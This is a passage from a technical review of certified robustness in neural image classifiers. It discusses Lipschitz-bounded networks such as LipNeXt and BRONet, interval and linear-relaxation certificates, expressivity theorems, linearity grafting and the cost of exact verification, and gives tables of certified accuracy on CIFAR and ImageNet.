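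On all 1,000 classes and without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1 and from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255. BRONet, with only 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% at radius 36/255 without generated images and 40.7% with two million generated images.

### Certificates for new images

Leino worries that training rounds corners only near training images, because rounding them elsewhere doesn't reduce the training loss. A test image near an unrounded corner might then not get a certificate, even if the decision boundary there is correct and far enough away.

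If this problem is serious, larger networks should certify more of their training images but not necessarily more test images. More training data should help by placing examples near more of the corners.

LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 partly fit this pattern. Without generated training images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 59.2% to 58.8% at 72/255 and from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the declines they saw in larger networks to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. Adding generated images to the training data raised the larger network's certified accuracy at 108/255 to 54.9%, and doubling the network's size then improved certified accuracy slightly at every radius.

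However, robust overfitting can occur without Leino's mechanism. It also occurs in adversarial training, which trains networks on attacked images and produces no certificates. In that case, the decision boundary itself ends up too close to new images, and the same could be true of LipNeXt. Attacking the test images would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy under attack held steady while certified accuracy fell, the level sets would be the likely cause.

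The decline could also reflect a different balance between small and large radii. An older network, AOL, certified only 64.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 but 49.0% at 108/255, and the latter was more than either LipNeXt trained without generated images. By contrast, the larger LipNeXt had higher ordinary accuracy than the smaller one but certified fewer images at large radii. The decline was specific to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has just as many training images, the same increase in size improved certified accuracy at all three radii, though only from 21.8% to 22.2% at the largest.

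Smaller certified networks, by contrast, seem to underfit. Hu and colleagues report that the original LiResNet could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. Their explanation for why generated images help does not involve corners. They think these images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its capacity on unusual images and those very close to the boundary.

*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that training with generated images lets designers increase network capacity "with little fear of overfitting". Training for longer had the most consistent benefit. According to the study, the number of generated images should stop mattering once there are enough to close the gap between training and test accuracy.

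Real images appear to improve certified accuracy much more than generated ones. Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. Adding four million generated images makes the training set about 80 times larger, or more than six doublings, which would add over 30 points at that rate. BRONet gained 7.7 points from them at 36/255. More data may therefore reduce Leino's problem, but generated images are an inefficient source of it.

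### Is the Lipschitz limit itself the obstacle?

Multiplying every score by ten increases both the margin and the Lipschitz constant tenfold, so the certified radius stays the same. The value of the constant can therefore affect certificates only through training, because the loss responds to the size of the scores. *LiST* (2026) makes a related point when it treats the loss's temperature, which divides the scores, as part of the Lipschitz constant. Some researchers nevertheless think that limiting the constant restricts capacity directly, and *LiST* argues that fixing it at 1 often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certification needs.

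Lai and colleagues make a more formal argument using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. They show that a network with Lipschitz constant L has a complexity of at most L/τ times the average length of the input vectors, where τ is the margin at which their loss reaches zero. They infer that a small L makes it hard to give every image a large margin.

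The bound is too weak to support this for CIFAR-10. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the images have an average vector length of about 30. For L = 1 and τ = 2, the bound is therefore about 15, but the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1. Functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can also certify every training image if the classes are far enough apart. The limited fit of real networks must therefore come from their architecture or training, which may be easier to change.

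### Other differences between the networks

The networks differ in ways that affect certified accuracy without necessarily involving linear regions. In each layer, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position, horizontally or vertically, so that different parts of the image can interact. When Hu and colleagues removed these shifts from the 256-million-parameter network, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, although the numbers of neurons and parameters stayed the same. Shifting every channel lowered it from 73.2% to 67.4%. Putting bends in all the channels instead of half, a more direct way to allow extra regions, changed it from 72.9% to 72.5%.

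Optimization also matters, but less. LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices with an approximation that lets small errors build up, and it corrects these errors once per training epoch. Leaving out this correction lowered the result by 0.9 points. Brau and colleagues caution that because training uses low-precision arithmetic, whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole process.

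LipNeXt is also not piecewise linear, because its final pooling layer allows curved level sets. Its results therefore can't show that a piecewise-linear network overcomes Leino's limit by adding regions.

BRONet's ImageNet version uses similar pooling. Lai and colleagues found that replacing a learned linear layer with Euclidean-norm pooling raised certified accuracy from 36.6% to 37.1% at a radius of 36/255 and from 18.7% to 18.8% at 108/255. If flat level sets were a major obstacle, one might expect a larger benefit, especially at the larger radius. But the change also removed learned weights, and curvature in one late layer may not help near every corner.

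### Accuracy under attack

A network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack, so the gap between these two figures limits how much a better certificate could raise the certified accuracy of the same network. Lai and colleagues trained the 37-million-parameter BRONet without generated images and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. Their CIFAR-10 results divide the test images into four groups.

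| Radius | Misclassified without an attack | Successfully attacked | Neither attacked successfully nor certified | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 18.9% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 69.9% |
| 72/255 | 18.9% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 55.3% |
| 108/255 | 18.9% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 40.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, a perfect certificate for this network would add at most 6.2 points to certified accuracy. The other 23.9% of images are either misclassified or vulnerable, so certifying them would require a different classifier. Looseness in the certificate could matter more at 108/255, where the maximum gain is 22.2 points. On CIFAR-100, the maximum gain grows from 7.3 points at 36/255 to 16.1 at 108/255.

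The same figures give a rough idea of how loose the certified radii are. At a radius of 108/255, 62.6% of the images survive the attack. Interpolation between the certified results suggests that about the same share has a certified radius of at least 54/255, half as large. The other two radii also give ratios close to one half. This compares groups of images instead of individual ones, and a stronger attack would bring the ratio closer to 1.

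Corners in the decision boundary could explain a factor of two, but only if they are fairly complicated. If the level sets run parallel to the boundary, an image must lie beyond at least four perpendicular pieces of it to lose half its radius. A layerwise bound twice as large as the true Lipschitz constant would halve the radius of every image, even without corners. The gap includes both kinds of looseness, and adding regions addresses only the kind caused by corners.

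The gap also excludes images that lost their robustness because training flattened a corner, as it did in Leino's smaller networks, and such images could make up some of the 23.9%. Attacking one design at several sizes would show whether the gap narrows as networks grow, but LipNeXt's scaling results include only ordinary and certified accuracy.

Tighter certificates cannot account for all the progress since 2023. Hu and colleagues report that the certified accuracy of the extended LiResNet, trained with generated images, is higher than the accuracy of earlier certified networks under AutoAttack. Even a perfect certificate could not have raised the older networks' certified accuracy above their accuracy under attack, so the newer network must have learned a more robust decision boundary.

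## Capacity and certificates that do not use a Lipschitz constant

Some certificates bound a network's outputs over a particular set of inputs instead of bounding its slope everywhere. They usually let every input coordinate change by up to ε, so the set is a box centred on the input. The true radius is the largest ε for which the prediction stays the same throughout the box. For CIFAR-10, a common ε is 2/255, which lets all 3,072 numbers in an image change by up to two brightness levels at once.

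Using box distance removes the original reason for adding regions. In Leino's example, the input (3, 4) is a Euclidean distance of 5 from the boundary max(x₁, x₂) = 0. Lowering both coordinates by 4 reaches the boundary, and no smaller change does, so the true box radius is 4, the same as the margin. The radius and margin agree everywhere because the inputs at a fixed box distance from this right-angled corner form another right-angled corner. The box distance to any piecewise-linear boundary is piecewise linear, so the limit Leino proved for Euclidean distance does not apply. Extra regions can still affect these certificates in other ways.

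### How one neuron loosens a bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound through the network, one layer at a time. If a neuron's weighted sum lies between −1 and 3, its ReLU output lies between 0 and 3. The method is fast, but it ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x by −1 and 1.

Linear relaxations keep track of some of these dependencies. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum v lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always passes on v, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. Neither case needs any approximation. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u, called unstable, may switch within the box. The tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately, the triangle relaxation, allows any output that is at least 0, at least v and at most

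u·(v − l) / (u − l).

For v between −1 and 1, this upper limit is (v + 1)/2. At v = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to ½. In general, for v between l and u, the largest error is −u·l/(u − l). This error propagates through later layers towards the output, and every unstable neuron can add its own. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analysed relaxations that enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines, and bounded the output error in terms of the gaps between the lines.

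The network x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) computes Leino's class 1 score with a single ReLU. To certify an input of class 0, a method must prove that this score stays negative throughout the box. The table gives the largest ε at which each method succeeds.

| Input | The ReLU, for ε below 1 | True radius | Triangle relaxation | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −1) | always inactive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, −3) | always active | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
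| (−1, −1) | may switch | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

At (−1, −1), the weighted sum x₁ − x₂ ranges from −2ε to 2ε. The triangle relaxation therefore allows the ReLU to output up to (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε, which makes the score at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ε, or −1 + 2ε at the worst corner of the box. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound because it adds the highest value of x₂, −1 + ε, to the highest ReLU output, 2ε, although the two cannot occur together. Its bound is loose for the same reason at (−1, −3), where no neuron switches.

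A neuron is unstable if its switching surface crosses the box, or if the bounds on its weighted sum are too loose to rule out a crossing. For linear relaxations, then, only region borders that cross the box can loosen the certificate.

MinMax gives exact interval bounds for this function, because the limits of the larger of two independent quantities are easy to find. The added regions in the four-sort network, which has nine, raise the worst Euclidean ratio from 0.707 to 0.995 but loosen the interval bounds. The network rotates the plane between sorts, and interval analysis has to enclose each rotated box in a larger upright one. The three rotations and the output weights widen the interval by a factor of 2.36. The certified radius falls from the best possible interval value at both points, from 1 to 0.42 at (−1, −1) and from 4 to 2.11 at (3, 4).

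### What the theorems allow

More neurons can also make interval bounds tighter, if they are arranged well. Consider the function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) computes it, but for x between 0 and 2, intervals bound the output by −1 and 2. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, nest one ReLU inside another instead:

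1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, x)).

The outer ReLU cuts off impossible values, and the interval bounds are exactly 0 and 1. Both networks have the same three linear regions, so the region count does not determine how tight the bounds are.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses this kind of clipping to prove a theorem about all continuous functions on a closed and bounded set. For any such function and any error δ above zero, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the set. The proof cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice out of small bumps on a grid. Clipping limits each slice's interval error to the slice's height, and the bumps are narrow enough that at most four slices contribute to the error on any box.

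The theorem supports the idea that enough capacity can tighten a certificate, but the construction is enormous. With δ = 0.1 and a function that changes no faster than its inputs, the grid has 20 steps along each axis. The bumps then come from about 50,000 possible grid boxes with two inputs, and from more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ with 3,072. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extends the result to other activations and proves that no efficient general method can construct such networks. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes the task as NP-hard.

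Mirman and colleagues also proved that interval certificates cannot be exact even for three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. Suppose intervals could certify one ReLU network at all three points for every such radius. By continuity, its output would be zero at both −1 and 1. But whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, some interval strictly between those inputs has bounds that include that output. Here the bounds would include zero, so the certificate at 0 would fail for some radius below 1. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because for any one radius below 1, intervals can certify some network at all three points.

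A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues gives a stronger negative result for networks with one hidden layer. If points of alternating classes lie 2 apart, no such network, however wide, can have interval certificates of radius 0.5 at nine or more of them. This holds even if the network classifies the points robustly, and regardless of how many linear regions it has. The one-layer sawtooth from the folding constructions illustrates the cause. On its last segment all p neurons are active, and their slopes of 1, −2, 2 and so on nearly cancel. Interval analysis adds the absolute values of these slopes, so its output range widens 2p − 1 times as fast as the true range, or 17 times as fast with nine neurons.

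The 2023 paper by Baader and colleagues shows that, under the triangle relaxation, every convex piecewise-linear function of one input can be computed by a ReLU network with exact bounds, but no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact bounds on every box. The proof picks a point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ that no other switching surface crosses. Near that point, every ReLU either switches on the diagonal or does not switch, so a network with a single ReLU would give bounds at least as tight. On the square from 0 to 1, the single-ReLU network gives an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. In general, the error is half the side of the box. Extra neurons can't eliminate the boxes with inexact bounds, but they can make them smaller, so arbitrarily close approximation remains possible.

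Multi-neuron relaxations are tighter because they bound several ReLUs together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they are still inexact for some networks, even if they use the tightest possible convex set for all the neurons in each layer together. In one example, the first layer maps a square onto a triangle with two arms. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on that shape. A convex set that contains both arms must also contain the point (1, 1) between them, where the value is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0. For other networks the error can be arbitrarily large. The theorem also covers relaxations that span any fixed number of layers, and networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

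They also proved that adding a polynomial number of carefully chosen ReLUs can make a multi-neuron relaxation exact without changing the function the network computes. Relaxations that treat each neuron separately cannot be made exact this way. Because the function stays the same, the added neurons provide useful capacity without adding linear regions.

| Source | Certificate | Requirement | Possible? |
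|---|---|---|---|
| Baader and colleagues (2019) | Intervals | For each function and each δ, some network has bounds within δ on every box | yes |
| Mirman and colleagues | Intervals | One network certifies three points at every radius below the maximum | no |
| Mirman and colleagues | Intervals | One hidden layer certifies nine alternating points at half the maximum radius | no |
| Baader and colleagues (2023) | Triangle | Some ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂) has exact bounds on every box | no |
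| Mao and colleagues (2024) | Multi-neuron | The bounds are exact for every network | no |
| Mao and colleagues (2024) | Multi-neuron | For each piecewise-linear function, the bounds are exact for some network | yes |

### Width and depth in interval training

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how network size affects the tightness of interval bounds. They define tightness as the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the box that interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, so a value of 1 means the bounds are exact. Most of their theory concerns networks without activation functions, which have only one linear region. IBP is loose even for these networks, because it takes the absolute value of each weight matrix before multiplying the matrices, so any cancellation between positive and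 negative terms is lost.

For two layers of random weights with n neurons between them, tightness is about √(π/(2n)). At n = 500 it is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the width halves the tightness, and adding layers reduces it exponentially. ReLU networks show the same pattern before training.

Training to minimize the worst loss allowed by the IBP bounds raises tightness, up to 0.98 in one experiment, but severely restricts the network. In a product of two d × d matrices, exact interval bounds generally leave only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

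In trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the share of training images that IBP certified peaked at seven layers and fell in deeper networks. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width raised this share throughout, with diminishing returns. The next table gives certified accuracy on test images. IBP-R uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty, and SABR propagates a small box inside the full one.

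| Data and ε | Training | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

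The average gain is less than half a point. The paper reports that width helped in every setting, but its figures show a slight fall for IBP at 8/255. As with LipNeXt, the results favour width over depth, although the maximum region count grows faster with depth.

The paper attributes the benefit of width to reduced box growth, an explanation that does not involve regions either. If images vary in only k independent ways within a much larger input space, a linear layer of width k can preserve every image, but it still enlarges boxes. For k = 100, reconstructing the image makes the IBP box about 64 times wider, and even the smallest box containing all the possible outputs is about eight times wider than the input box. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth.

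Certification does not always require tight interval bounds, because a more precise method can certify the trained network. The next table compares four training methods on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. COLT uses no interval bounds.

| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Tightness at 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
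| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

The networks with loose interval bounds did best at the smaller radius, probably because training had restricted them less, but networks with tighter bounds did better at the larger radius.

### Why tighter relaxations can train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared how well tighter and looser relaxations work for training. They trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations and certified it at ε = 0.3. They scored each relaxation's tightness by how much it can certify on an ordinary network, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

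| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is always tighter than IBP but still did worse. With a perfect optimizer this could not happen, so the problem must lie in the optimization. Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties that IBP does not have. The first is sensitivity, meaning that small changes in the weights change the loss in a strongly nonlinear way. The second is discontinuity, meaning that the bounds can jump. For example, for an unstable ReLU whose input v lies between l and u, CROWN uses a single lower limit, which is 0 if −l is at least u, and v otherwise. With l = −1, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 makes the lowest output that this limit allows drop from 0 to −1. With hBox, the bounds can jump as soon as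 a region border enters the box. Gradients do not reflect these jumps.

### Keeping borders away from the data

Another approach is to make the network simpler around each input. If the whole box lies within one linear region, the margin there is affine, and its minimum is easy to compute exactly. In 2018, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein proposed obtaining provable robustness by maximizing the size of linear regions. Xiao and colleagues penalized unstable ReLUs during training. In 2022, Chen and colleagues introduced linearity grafting, which replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions that have learned slopes and offsets.

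Chen and colleagues chose neurons that were often unstable and seemed unimportant. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead choose unstable neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights, since these contribute most to the error. They then fine-tune the network on attacked images. The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 network with 17 million parameters at ε = 2/255, using an exact verifier with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

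| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified | Unstable neurons | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grafting | 89.6% | 74.1% | 0.2% | 17.3% | 160 s |
| Chen and colleagues' grafting | 78.7% | 62.2% | 9.4% | 9.2% | 270 s |
| Han and Kim's grafting | 79.6% | 62.6% | 32.3% | 8.8% | 182 s |
| The same with a stability penalty and pruning | 68.9% | 55.8% | 51.4% | 1.2% | 31 s |

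Before grafting, 73.9% of images survived the attack without receiving a certificate, compared with 4.4% in the last row. Most of the original network's apparent robustness could not be verified in the time allowed, and removing bends made much of it verifiable. It also lowered accuracy under attack by 18 points and ordinary accuracy by 21 points.

Removing too many bends can reduce the share of images that are certified. On MNIST, the version with the stability penalty and pruning had only 0.25% unstable neurons and was certified on 81.8% of images. The version that combined Chen and colleagues' grafting with Xiao and colleagues' penalty had 5.05% unstable neurons and was certified on 95.3%.

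Han and Kim explain the gains with a lemma that grafting, which replaces an unstable ReLU with a linear function, never raises the local Lipschitz constant if the slope is at most 1. The lemma is false in general for the exact constant. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero everywhere, but replacing the second ReLU with x gives it a slope of −1 for negative x, which raises the constant from 0 to 1. Their measurements are better evidence. In a smaller network, the local constant fell from 65.95 to 16.63 after grafting with the stability penalty.

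### The cost of exact verification

An exact verifier removes the error caused by an unstable neuron by considering the neuron's two states separately. At (−1, −1) in Leino's example, it splits the box along the diagonal. The score is x₁ on one side and x₂ on the other, and both stay negative for every ε below 1, so the verifier recovers the true radius.

Many verifiers express this as an optimization problem with a variable z for each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, write the constraints on the ReLU output y as

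y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ v − l·(1 − z), y ≤ u·z.

If z may take any value between 0 and 1, these constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. Requiring z to be 0 or 1 makes them exact, but each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of possible combinations of states. The combinations that occur correspond to the activation regions that intersect the box, so upper bounds on region counts also limit how many occur.

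A verifier rarely has to examine every region, because a relaxation often verifies a large part of the box at once. The number of regions is therefore closer to an upper bound on the verifier's work than a prediction of it. On one small CIFAR-10 network, Han and Kim measured a verification time of 29 seconds with 5.1% of neurons unstable after grafting, but 17 seconds with 7.4% unstable after training with MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks.

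Plate and colleagues directly reduced the number of regions in networks that stand in for chemical processes in a larger optimization problem. Their method shifts thresholds so that neurons that are almost always off never switch on, then removes them. It also merges neurons with similar patterns and keeps neurons that are almost always on from switching off. The method cut computing time by 40–50%, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. The study did not test robustness, but exact verifiers solve the same kind of problem.

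### When extra regions help

The most useful extra capacity for these certificates often adds no linear regions. Nested ReLUs can clip impossible values, and extra neurons can tighten a multi-neuron relaxation, both without changing the network's function. Extra regions help when separating the classes requires them. If their borders stay outside the boxes around the data, they don't loosen a linear relaxation, though the weights they require may still loosen interval bounds.

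Borders inside the boxes are harmful unless they improve the classifier by more than they loosen the bounds, and the best number of them is above zero. In Han and Kim's comparison at 2/255, 1.5% of neurons were unstable and 49.5% of images were certified with plain IBP training. The corresponding figures were 7.4% and 57.0% with MTL-IBP, and 5.7% and 58.3% for a network trained with the CTBench library.
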